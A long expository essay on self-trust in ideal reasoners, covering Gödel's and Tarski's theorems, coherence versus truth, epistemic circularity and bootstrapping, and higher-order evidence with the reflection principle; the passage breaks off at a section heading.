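# How far a truth-seeking reasoner can trust its own beliefs

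## Belief, proof and truth in a reasoner that can describe itself

An agent that wants above all to believe what is true can rely only on its own senses, memory and ways of drawing conclusions, and it checks each belief against its other beliefs. Philosophers have long asked whether people in this position ever hold the truth or only their own version of it. Logicians can ask the same about an ideal reasoner, an imagined agent that follows stated rules of inference or probability without error. Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski proved part of the answer for such reasoners in the 1930s. The reasoners in their theorems have unlimited time and memory, so the limits the theorems set do not come from a shortage of either.

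"Its own truth" can mean what the agent believes, what its rules can prove, or what is actually true. For example, a pupil may believe, because a teacher said so, that the three lines that halve the angles of a triangle meet in one point. This also follows from the axioms of geometry, and it is true. The three senses agree here, but they can differ. The pupil may also believe, wrongly, that the meeting point is always equally far from the three corners, when it is in fact equally far from the three sides. One can call both the pupil's beliefs and the results of the pupil's rules internal truth, meaning whatever a reasoner's own standards count as true, whether or not it is.

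A simple account of truth is enough. In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski started from Aristotle and required any use of the word "true" to imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. He added that this does not provide a test for whether a sentence is true. Someone who wants to know whether certain lines in a triangle meet will learn from the definition only that the sentence saying so is true if they do, and will still need geometry to find out whether they do.

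### Standards for beliefs and for proofs

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which require this forecaster to have credence 0.3 in no rain. If her credence in no rain were 0.5 instead, she would think it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost her $1.20 and would be certain to return only $1.

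A forecaster in a desert who gives rain 0.7 every morning, and no rain 0.3, is coherent but not calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the claims she holds with credence x turn out true about a fraction x of the time, so it would have to rain on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gave 0.7. Calibration, unlike coherence, depends on the actual weather, but forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where rain falls on 30 days in 100, someone who gives it 0.3 every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

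The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (revised 2025) defines a formal system as a set of axioms with rules of inference, where a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier ones by a rule. For example, a system might have the axioms "Socrates is a man" and "if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal", and a single rule that lets one infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". It proves "Socrates is mortal" in three lines. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number after a given one, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction.

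A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In the usual logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "0 = 1", so it is useless. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove false sentences. For example, if the tiny system's axioms were instead "Socrates is a fish" and "if Socrates is a fish, Socrates has gills", it would be consistent but not sound.

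So consistency, like coherence, concerns only how a reasoner's own opinions fit together, while soundness and calibration also depend on the facts. In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023) note that a theory "may be consistent but wrong", and they construct reasoners whose theories stay that way permanently. Such a reasoner can revise both its theory and its interpretation of that theory, and its language is rich enough to describe those revisions. It can therefore choose in advance a way of updating that will explain whatever happens next. No observation would then ever disprove its current beliefs, but this would not bring them any closer to the truth.

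### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

Peano arithmetic is about numbers, but Gödel showed that it can describe its own sentences if each one is given a number. Any numbering works if there is a mechanical way to get from a sentence to its number and back. Moschovakis's lecture notes, *The theorems of Tarski and Gödel* (2021), give every symbol a code and use the codes as exponents of successive primes. The three-symbol formula "v₀ = 0" becomes 2¹⁵ × 3⁷ × 5¹¹, roughly 3.5 quadrillion, and factorising that number recovers the symbols in order.

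These numbers let us translate facts about sentences into facts of arithmetic. Negating a sentence corresponds to an operation on its number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it can be expressed by an arithmetical formula that is true of two numbers x and y exactly when x is the number of a proof of sentence number y. "P is provable" then becomes "some number is the number of a proof of P", which logicians write as □P.

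If the system proves P, it also proves □P, since it can take the number of the proof and verify it. But if it does not prove P, it may well be unable to prove that it doesn't, because a search for a proof ends only if a proof exists.

With the numbering in place comes the step on which all the rest depends, the diagonal lemma. For any property A that the system can express, there is a sentence D such that the system proves

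D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the number of D and ↔ means "if and only if". Loosely, D is equivalent to "I have property A".

The proof is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives it in full. Some formulas, such as "x is even", have a blank. Filling the blank with a number is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it, and the number can be the formula's own. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence obtained by filling the blank of formula number x with x has property A". Let k be B's number, and let D be the sentence obtained by filling the blank in B with k. Written out, D is "the sentence obtained by filling the blank of formula number k with k has property A". Formula number k is B, and filling its blank with k gives D, so D is true exactly if D has property A. The system can prove this equivalence because every step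 was a calculation.

The "I" is only a manner of speaking. The system proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), which is weaker than saying that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same meaning, but is enough for the theorems.

### Truth and provability come apart

In the June 1969 issue of *Scientific American*, Tarski presented the liar sentence, which Greek logicians already knew, by having one printed in red. It stated that the red sentence on that page was false, and the page had no other red sentence. The sentence is therefore false if it is true and true if it is false. Tarski attributed the contradiction to everyday language having names for all its own sentences and a word "true" that can be applied to any of them. Forbidding sentences that mention themselves would not help, because the contradiction can arise without them. Tarski's example was an imagined book of a hundred pages with one sentence on each. Each of the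 first ninety-nine sentences states that the next one is true, and the last states that the first is false.

The diagonal lemma turns this puzzle into a theorem. Suppose a consistent system that contains enough arithmetic had a formula T for truth. T would have to satisfy the snow condition, meaning that the system proves T(⌜P⌝) ↔ P for every sentence P. Applying the lemma to the property "not T" gives a sentence L for which the system proves L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝), where ¬ means "not". But the snow condition for L is T(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together they give T(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction, so no such formula exists. This is Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. Defining truth for one language requires a second, richer language, which Tarski called the metalanguage.

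Some truths of arithmetic have no proof in arithmetic. Arithmetic can define its own provability, as □ shows, but not its own truth, so the provable sentences and the true sentences must differ. Every provable sentence is true, because the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, so the difference must consist of true sentences that the system does not prove. Gödel first reached this result by this route in 1930, while trying to use arithmetic to prove the consistency of a stronger theory. But many in the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers around him, regarded the notion of truth as suspect or even as nonsense, and he worked hard to do without it. His published proof, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (Gödel, 1931), is about provability alone.

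Apply the diagonal lemma to "not provable". The result is a sentence G for which the system proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose the system proves G. Then it also proves □G, and from the equivalence it gets ¬G, so it is inconsistent. Now suppose it proves ¬G. By the equivalence it also proves □G, the claim that some number is the number of a proof of G. If the system is consistent, no number is, and the system can prove this separately for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. It would then prove that such a number exists while also proving, for each particular number, that it is not the one. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Gödel had to assume a somewhat stronger property that does. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough. With Rosser's improvement, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence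 it can neither prove nor refute.

If the system is consistent, G is also true, because G is equivalent to its own unprovability and the system does not prove it. This gives us a more serious version of the fish example. Adding ¬G to Peano arithmetic as an axiom creates no contradiction, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove G, but ¬G is a false statement about whole numbers. A reasoner that adopted the new system would start from a false belief and could draw conclusions forever without reaching a contradiction.

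The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The system can express "this system is consistent" as ¬□(0 = 1). The first half of the argument above showed that if the system is consistent, G is unprovable, which amounts to G. The essential work is to carry out that reasoning inside the system (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel's theorems*), which then proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. John von Neumann heard Gödel announce the first theorem at a conference in September 1930 and found the second on his own. When he wrote to Gödel about it in November, Gödel had already sent it off for publication.

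The second theorem depends on how the system describes its own provability. Rosser's proof used a modified notion, on which a sentence counts as provable only if it has a proof and its negation has no earlier one. In a consistent system, this notion applies to exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one, and with it the system can prove its own "consistency". That proof is no evidence that the system is consistent, because the definition excludes the cases that would reveal an inconsistency.

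### What the theorems do not show

The first incompleteness theorem fails if any one of its conditions is dropped. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves everything. The system whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic is also complete, but no mechanical procedure can decide which sentences are its axioms. The theorem requires only a little arithmetic, mainly addition and multiplication of whole numbers. (The usual proofs of the second theorem need slightly more.) The theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete. So are the elementary theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry, and Tarski pointed out that in them the provable sentences are exactly the true ones. For a reasoner interested only in these subjects, internal truth and truth would be the same. But provability may not be definable in such languages, in which case the reasoner could not use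 them to describe its own proofs.

An actual reasoner may not meet the theorems' conditions. People change their minds and contradict themselves, and nobody has a list of their axioms. The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* makes a similar point about large language models. It says that they are not theories in the logician's sense, that "consistent" has no well-defined meaning when applied to them, and that the theorems apply to a model only insofar as it operates as a theorem prover. This seems right, so any lesson the theorems offer about people or machines depends on idealising them.

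Proof is relative to a system, since G is unprovable in one system and trivially provable in another that has G as an axiom. The theorems suggest that truth is not relative in this way, though some readers take them to show that it is. If "true" meant only "provable by my rules", the rules could not miss any true sentence, but in systems of the kind in question they miss at least one. The second theorem also does not make consistency unknowable. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. A doubter may ask for reasons to accept that form of induction, and the theorems do not rule out having them.

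The philosopher J.R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds surpass every machine, because people can see that G is true when the machine cannot prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that the argument fails. People can see only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, a person would have to recognise in every case whether a system is consistent, and there is little reason to think that people can.

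Some self-description succeeds. A system can number its sentences, verify its proofs and prove of each theorem that it is a theorem. It can also define truth in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* reports a result of Azriel Levy about set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. Levy sorted the sentences of set theory into levels of complexity and showed that for each level, set theory has a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of that level. Every sentence is equivalent to one at some level. The liar paradox does not return, because the negation of a sentence need not belong to the same level as the sentence itself. No consistent system of this kind has a single formula that picks out the true ones among all its sentences.

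A reasoner that can describe itself can therefore define its internal truth, meaning what it can prove, but not truth itself. There are four main positions on how far it may still rely on itself. The first is that a reasoner can judge only by its own standards, since it must use them even when checking them. The second is that higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, must be able to overrule what one believes. The third comes from logic and holds that no consistent reasoner can certify itself. It rests on Gödel's second theorem and on Löb's theorem, which settles exactly which claims of its own soundness a system can prove. The fourth is that self-trust, a reasoner's reliance on its own faculties and rules as guides to truth, is still possible, but in degrees, through the reasoner's credences about its own credences.

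## The view that a reasoner has only its own standards to judge by

The first of the four positions is that a reasoner can test its faculties and rules only by using them, so it has only its own standards to judge by. For example, someone checking whether her eyesight is reliable can touch an object she sees or ask a friend what he sees, but either way she relies on her senses. This position is hard to deny, but philosophers disagree about what follows from it. Some have concluded that truth is nothing more than agreement with the rest of what one believes.

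### Checking a faculty by using it

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it as ridiculous to try to prove by reasoning that reason is reliable as to ask a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say yes whether he was honest or not.

William Alston gave the problem its modern name in *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986). Suppose a friend believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can check by looking, but then you rely on sight. A camera only postpones the problem, because someone has to look at the photographs or read whatever instrument analyzes them. Alston also imagined an ecology so advanced that it could work out that the bird was there without anyone seeing it, as astronomers worked out Neptune's position before they saw the planet, but the laws of that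 science would still rest on observations.

Less direct arguments have the same problem. Our senses let us predict and control events, and different observers mostly agree, which would be surprising if the senses misled us. But we check predictions by looking, and we learn whether other people agree by listening to them. Alston called a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. He did not claim to have proved this, and he left open that an argument from pure reason, such as Descartes attempted, might support the senses. That argument would still depend on reason, which has no independent support either.

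This fault is subtler than assuming what one wants to prove. Imagine a long list of entries such as "at nine o'clock she believed there was a tree in front of her, and there was". If 97% of her beliefs on the list were true, we could infer that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not among the premises, but anyone who had to defend the second half of each entry would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception.

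Alston argued that such a list can still justify the conclusion that perception is reliable. If a belief based on sense experience in the usual way is justified as long as there is no strong reason against it, then someone can be justified in believing each entry without first having any view about perception in general. She can then reach the conclusion by ordinary induction. Requiring her to be justified beforehand in believing that perception is reliable seems to start an infinite regress, because if experience needs the support of that further belief, it is hard to see why the two together should not need the support of yet another.

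The circularity does mean that the list cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, since that person will doubt the entries too. Nor can anyone justify every premise in turn. A person who keeps asking what entitles her to each premise soon has to assume that perception is reliable, which is what she set out to prove. So a person can be justified in trusting her senses without being able to show at every step that she is.

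The argument can also be made for too many sources. Alston later admitted that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a track record compiled by gazing into the ball could show its reliability equally well.

### Why a rational method recommends itself

A reasoner that compares its method with others to choose the most accurate still needs a method to estimate which one that is, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (Lewis 1971). He compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader looking for the best one would first have to decide whose ranking to trust.

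Lewis called a method immodest if someone using it to estimate the accuracy of methods would rate it at least as accurate as any rival. He argued that nobody can stably trust a method that fails this test. Anyone who trusted it would estimate that some rival is more accurate and, if they wanted accuracy, would switch to that rival.

We can see how this works for a single credence with the Brier score, a measure of inaccuracy named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives rain credence x, her penalty is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. Suppose her actual credence in rain is 0.7. She can then calculate the penalty she expects from announcing any number x:

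0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x².

The expected penalty is 0.21 at x = 0.7 and 0.25 at x = 0.9. It equals 0.21 + (x − 0.7)², so it is higher at every number other than 0.7. For any credence p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². A coherent reasoner that measures accuracy this way therefore expects its own credence to be more accurate than any other specific number it could adopt on the same evidence.

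The result depends on the measure. Suppose the penalty were the distance from the truth, which is 1 − x if it rains and x if it doesn't. The forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 from announcing 0.7 but 0.30 from announcing 1, so she would have reason to claim certainty she lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a worse consequence. If exactly one of three claims must be true, coherent credences of ⅓ in each always incur a total penalty of 4/3 on this measure, while incoherent credences of 0 in each always incur a total of 1.

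One argument for the Brier score and measures like it doesn't depend on their making coherent reasoners immodest. This matters because a critic could say that philosophers prefer the Brier score for that very reason, which would make the immodesty unsurprising. The argument starts from Frank Ramsey's remark that someone who will think the same way about every yellow toadstool should believe each one unwholesome to a degree equal to the proportion that are. If 70 in 100 are unwholesome, the Brier score gives credence 0.7 a total penalty of 21 and credence 1 a total of 30. Simple distance gives them 42 and 30, so someone who is certain that every yellow toadstool is unwholesome does better. If Ramsey was right, that counts against simple distance.

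Immodesty is little evidence that a forecaster is right. A second forecaster with credence 0.2 in rain also expects her own credence to do best, and at most one of the two can be right about how often it rains on such days. The desert forecaster who gives rain 0.7 every morning expects an average penalty of 0.21, but her actual average is 0.49 if it never rains.

Lewis knew that immodesty is too easy to achieve. He borrowed the example of a fortune teller who looked into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". He also found a case where the immodest method is a bad one. He considered the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's family of methods, which predict the next item from the sample seen so far plus an imaginary sample spread evenly over the possible kinds. The larger the imaginary sample, the more cautious the method. If balls can be red or black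 and we have seen one red ball, an imaginary sample of two gives the next ball a ⅔ chance of being red. Lewis scored the methods on their estimates from many possible samples and proved that, given any evidence of this kind, exactly one method in the family is immodest. When everything seen so far is of one kind, it is the method with no imaginary sample, which is certain after a single red ball that the next will be red.

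Lewis refused to accept this. He still required immodesty, since giving it up would mean trusting a method while ignoring its results, and he proposed reconsidering the family of methods or the measure of accuracy instead. He relied on his judgement that certainty after one ball is absurd, which is another case of judging a standard by one's other standards.

### Whether truth is just agreement among beliefs

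All this supports the modest claim that we judge what is true by our own standards. It does not imply the stronger claim that truth is just coherence with our beliefs. Someone with only one clock has to tell the time by it, but the clock can still be wrong.

The strong claim still has a serious history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, the theory holds that the truth of a proposition consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. The propositions must at least be consistent, and on most versions they must also support each other, so coherence here means more than obeying the laws of probability. According to the encyclopedia article *Coherence Theory of Truth*, the theory is characteristic of Leibniz, Spinoza, Hegel and Bradley, and it later attracted Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel, who admired the systems of pure mathematics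 and theoretical physics.

The best case for the coherence theory of truth, on which truth consists in coherence among beliefs, is that it explains how testing beliefs against other beliefs could lead to truth. We can compare a clock with the sun, but nobody can compare all her beliefs with bare facts, because whatever she notices about the facts becomes another belief. If truth were a relation to something she can never inspect, it would be mysterious how such testing could lead to it. The theory also seems to fit parts of mathematics, such as elementary Euclidean geometry, where truth and provability coincide. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that philosophers often dismiss the theory too glibly and that the usual division between coherence and correspondence, or agreement with the facts, needs rethinking.

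The standard objection, which The Philosophers' Magazine calls the "Bishop Stubbs objection", comes from Bertrand Russell. William Stubbs, a historian and bishop, died a natural death, but one can invent a coherent story in which he was hanged for murder. If coherence with some set of claims were enough for truth, it would be true that he was hanged.

A coherence theorist will reply that only certain sets of beliefs count, and must then say which. The set might be what people now believe, but then nobody could be wrong about a matter on which everyone's beliefs fit together. It might be what people like us would believe at the end of all inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version gives up the idea that a claim may be true even though nobody could ever know it. It also puts at risk the principle that every claim is either true or false. Suppose nobody recorded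 how many trees stood in a certain Roman garden and no trace of it survives. The number was presumably odd or even, but no amount of inquiry would settle which. The set might instead be what an omniscient being would believe. This seems to give the right answers, but an ordinary reasoner can no longer find out what is true just by making its own beliefs cohere.

### A consistent theory that is wrong about itself

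Arithmetic provides a counterexample that doesn't depend on an invented story. The theory T is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. In terms of numbers, the axiom is that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic.

Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and let T be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The added axiom is then false, but T is still consistent. If T led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

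A reasoner that believed T could look for the proof of 0 = 1 by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on, and calculating each time that the number does not encode such a proof. T proves each of these results, but it also proves that some number does encode such a proof. So however many numbers the reasoner checked, it would conclude only that it had not looked far enough. Since T contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also be a contradiction in T. The reasoner would therefore believe that its own rules lead to a contradiction, but would never find one.

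The reasoner can still miss the error if it uses credences instead of proofs. A consistent theory always has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. T's models contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these serves as the missing proof. A reasoner can pick such a model and give credence 1 to every sentence that holds in it and 0 to every sentence that doesn't. These credences are coherent. The reasoner expects a Brier penalty of 0 for its belief in the extra axiom, but its actual penalty is 1, the maximum.

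A coherence theorist might object that T is not really coherent, since it proves that some number has a property and also proves, of each particular number, that it lacks that property. Gödel's original proof assumed a condition that rules out exactly this. But a theory can meet that condition and still be false. If Peano arithmetic meets it, so does the theory that adds to Peano arithmetic the false statement that Peano arithmetic does not meet it.

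Another reply is that T conflicts with what mathematicians believe. But the imagined reasoner doesn't share their beliefs, and its own beliefs are consistent with each other and support each other. The coherence theorist has to explain why truth depends on coherence with the mathematicians' beliefs rather than the reasoner's. The natural explanation is that the mathematicians are right about the numbers, but this relies on a notion of truth that goes beyond coherence.

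### Beliefs that explain every later observation

Pavlovic and Pavlovic describe how a reasoner could make predictions about the world without ever running into its mistakes. Their construction needs a universal language, such as a general programming language, in which every process under study has a description. It also needs an interpreter that runs the descriptions. Running a description is a process, so it has a description too, and a description can take any description as input, including itself. The diagonal lemma uses the same step when it fills a formula's blank with the formula's own number.

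Their first result concerns processes that respond to what people believe about them. They mention Macbeth, who kills the king after the witches foretell that he will be king himself. To build a self-confirming explanation, one describes a process that takes an explanation as input and reacts to it, then gives that description a copy of itself. The resulting explanation correctly predicts what will happen once someone adopts it.

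The second result adds change over time. An explanation now has to predict both what the process will do next and which explanation the reasoner will hold afterwards. Normally, a reasoner learns that it was wrong when the explanation it needs after an observation conflicts with the one it expected to need. Pavlovic and Pavlovic build the rule for updating into the description, so that the explanation at each stage already accounts for the ones that will follow it. New observations still change the reasoner's beliefs, but only in ways that the old beliefs allowed for. The beliefs are complete in the sense that they make testable predictions but no test will refute them. An astrologer would come close to this if her doctrine specified in advance, for every possible outcome of a forecast, which planet had interfered and what she should believe next.

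Such beliefs may still be true, since a correct explanation of a process would also survive every test. But surviving tests no longer helps to tell a true explanation from a false one. A theory can be consistent and still wrong, because a theory with a model is free of contradiction even if the actual world does not resemble that model. Pavlovic and Pavlovic suggest that chatbots and other learning programs might drift into beliefs that survive every test whether or not they are true. This is speculation for now, as they have tried their constructions only on toy examples.

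### A gauge certified by its own readings

A reasoner can also produce what looks like evidence for its own reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. The gauge is very reliable, but she has no evidence of this. One day she sees that it reads "full" and therefore believes that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same on many other days and infers by induction that the gauge is reliable.

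Vogel called this bootstrapping. Each step is of a kind that usually leads to true beliefs. So the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process implies that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable. This seems absurd, because she has compared the gauge only with itself. Vogel concluded that the theory is wrong. Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem arises for any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before one knows that the source is reliable.

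Requiring a reasoner to know that a source is reliable before it can know anything from that source leads to a circle. To learn that the source is reliable, the reasoner has to know that some of the beliefs it produced are true, but it cannot know that until it knows the source is reliable. Checking the first source against a second raises the same question about the second. Ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. Knowledge of one's own reliability therefore seems impossible with the requirement and too easy to get without it.

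Roxanne's case does differ from that of someone who trusts her senses. Roxanne could measure the petrol with a dipstick, so the gauge is not a basic source in Alston's sense, and she has no excuse for relying on it alone. Her procedure also could not have shown that the gauge was faulty. If the needle were stuck at "full", she would have counted a success every day. By contrast, as Alvin Goldman pointed out, if vision went wrong at random, it would produce many contradictory beliefs and we would notice. The fact that our observations mostly agree is therefore some evidence in favour of the senses, even though we need the senses to collect it. But it is no evidence against systematic error, which would leave our observations in agreement.

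### Starting with trust that evidence can remove

An agent that wants above all to believe the truth has a reason, by its own standards, not to accept a state in which nothing can count against its beliefs, unless it is already certain. Suppose the forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain can consult a barometer, and thinks it equally likely that the reading will raise her credence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. Her expected Brier penalty would be 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The average is 0.17, which is lower than the 0.21 she expects if she doesn't look. She regards 0.7 as the best credence on her present evidence, but still expects to do better with more evidence. She would lose that expected improvement if she treated every reading as confirmation.

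This argument cannot persuade a reasoner with credence 1, such as the believer in T, who expects a penalty of 0 and so sees nothing to gain from looking at evidence. An agent that cares about truth should therefore be very reluctant to become certain of anything that evidence might bear on. The argument also assumes that the forecaster will read the barometer correctly and draw the right conclusion from it, so she must already have some trust in her own faculties.

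Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust our faculties without evidence that they are reliable. He took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared certain assumptions to the hinges of a door, which have to stay in place for the door to turn. On Wright's view, we may take the reliability of perception for granted because inquiry could not begin if we had to establish it first. Duncan Pritchard objected that this seems to show only that trusting our senses is practical. A sceptic can agree that we have no alternative and still deny that this gives us any reason to think our senses are accurate. The objection seems correct, and nothing in Wright's argument makes our faculties more likely to be reliable.

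But a reasoner can trust a faculty from the start and still stop trusting it when there is evidence against it. Michael Bergmann discussed someone who has come to doubt her colour vision. The doubt removes her justification for her beliefs about colours, and she cannot restore it by looking at more coloured things, because she would be using the beliefs that are in doubt. An optician's test might restore it, because she would learn the result by hearing or reading it, using faculties she still trusts. She would still be judging by her own standards, but she would have used some of them to correct another.

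Such a person no longer satisfies the reflection principle, the rule that one's credence in a claim, given that one's own present or future credence in it is x, should be x. And if she may trust her own faculties without proof, she needs a reason not to give other people the same initial trust, since their faculties are much like hers.

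## The view that evidence about oneself must be able to overrule one's beliefs

A hospital doctor settles on a diagnosis and prescribes a treatment. She then learns from a nurse that she has been awake for 36 hours. She knows that people make mistakes when they go without sleep, so she becomes less confident in the diagnosis and rechecks her reasoning. The philosopher Christensen used this case in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) to ask how learning something about oneself can change what one should believe about something else.

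The nurse's remark is higher-order evidence, because it concerns the doctor's reasoning and not the patient. Such evidence can have the same effect on a credence as ordinary evidence. Someone who expects sun tomorrow should become less confident if she sees a worse forecast or learns that her own predictions are usually too optimistic. Unlike the forecast, the news about her optimism suggests that she made a mistake earlier, and it bears on the weather only for that reason.

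### Setting aside good reasons

Christensen also imagined a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. It affects 80% of those who take it, and the people affected feel normal and defend absurd answers with complete confidence. A volunteer drinks some coffee and is asked, as a practice question, what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenter then tells her that the drug was in the coffee.

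She should now be much less confident, even if she is immune. This is odd, because the premises entail her answer, she has no reason to doubt them, and no further evidence can weaken an entailment. Christensen concluded that she has to set aside, or "bracket", some of her reasons. If she used them fully, she could argue that her answer is right, that the drug makes people answer wrongly, and that she is therefore probably immune. But affected volunteers argue the same way. A friend who drank no coffee can know everything the volunteer knows, including that she took the drug, and remain certain of the answer.

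Ordinary evidence against an argument works differently from evidence about oneself. Suppose a juror is sure that a man called Jocko committed a murder, and then learns that he has an identical twin. The evidence of Jocko's guilt is now weaker, whoever is considering it. If she learns instead that someone has given her a drug that distorts her judgement of explanations, the evidence against Jocko is as strong as before, but she can't trust her own assessment of it.

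Bracketing can conflict with coherence. Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* describes a pilot, Amelia, who has a note from a reliable friend with two facts about some people's birthdays. She correctly deduces a third from them, then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. She should lose confidence in her deduction, but she has no new reason to doubt the note. If her credence is 0.98 that both of the friend's facts are true and only 0.6 that the third is, she is incoherent, because a conclusion cannot be less probable than the premises that together entail it.

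Christensen thinks Amelia should accept the incoherence, which he considers the more rational option but still a departure from an ideal. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that higher-order evidence affects what it is rational to believe, in which case Amelia may stay as confident as her logic warrants. That seems hard to accept when she is a pilot deciding how far she can fly. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could also be in her position, since it could receive strong but misleading evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.

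### Why a reasoner that knows its credences seems unable to doubt them

Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. Write P(A | B) for a reasoner's credence in A on the supposition that B is true. If P₀ stands for her present credences and P₁ for her credences at some later time, the principle is

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x.

If a reasoner expects to learn more and to reason well, it makes sense for her to match her current credence to the one she supposes she will have later. Supposing that tomorrow evening she will have credence 0.9 that it will rain, she should have credence 0.9 now. This rule fails if she expects to take a drug that makes people certain they can fly, or if she expects to forget something. Someone who had eggs for breakfast knows that a year from now she may be unsure whether she did, but this gives her no reason to be unsure today.

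The same-time version replaces the later credences with the present ones:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x.

Many philosophers have found this version undeniable. It rules out thinking "my credence in rain is 0.7, and given that it is, rain is less likely than that." Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, showed how it follows from coherence if the reasoner also knows her own credences perfectly. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.7 and she is certain that it is. Conditioning on something she is already certain of changes none of her credences, so P(rain | P(rain) = 0.7) equals P(rain), which is 0.7. She gives probability zero to her credence being any other number, so conditioning on one would mean dividing by zero. The principle therefore holds in the only case where the conditional credence is defined.

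This is a problem for the doctor because, after hearing from the nurse, she seems to need a credence in her diagnosis that is lower than x, on the supposition that her credence in it is x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, by Sherrilyn Roush, calls this pattern refraction. A coherent reasoner who knows her own credences perfectly can never show it, even if she has barely slept.

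Christensen answered that an ideal reasoner would not be certain of her own credences. She might always be right about them, but she could be certain of that only if she were certain that her introspection never fails, and no evidence could justify that. Once she is less than certain, the same-time principle can fail. Suppose psychologists tell you that most people have a hidden credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. You may think it unlikely that you have this credence. But supposing you do, as millions of others do, your credence that you are the Messiah should still be less than one in a million.

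This helps less than it might seem to, because you can coherently hold this attitude only towards a credence that you probably don't have. Christensen's other example is a man planning a walk around London who suspects himself of optimism. His credence in sun is 0.8, and he is 90% confident that it is 0.8. Conditional on its being 0.8, his credence in sun is only 0.6. The probability of sun must therefore be at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The case in which he is wrong about his own credence can add at most 0.1, so coherence requires a credence in sun between 0.54 and 0.64. He cannot coherently keep his credence of 0.8 while distrusting it this much and being this sure that he has it.

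The same arithmetic applies to other people's credences. If the man is fairly sure that his wife has credence 0.8 in sun, and he thinks sun is only 60% likely when she has that credence, then his own credence must again be close to 0.6. Christensen inferred that we owe our own beliefs respect because we have a general duty to take account of anything we regard as an indicator of the truth, and our own credences are one indicator among others.

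### Why one can't coherently think oneself an anti-expert

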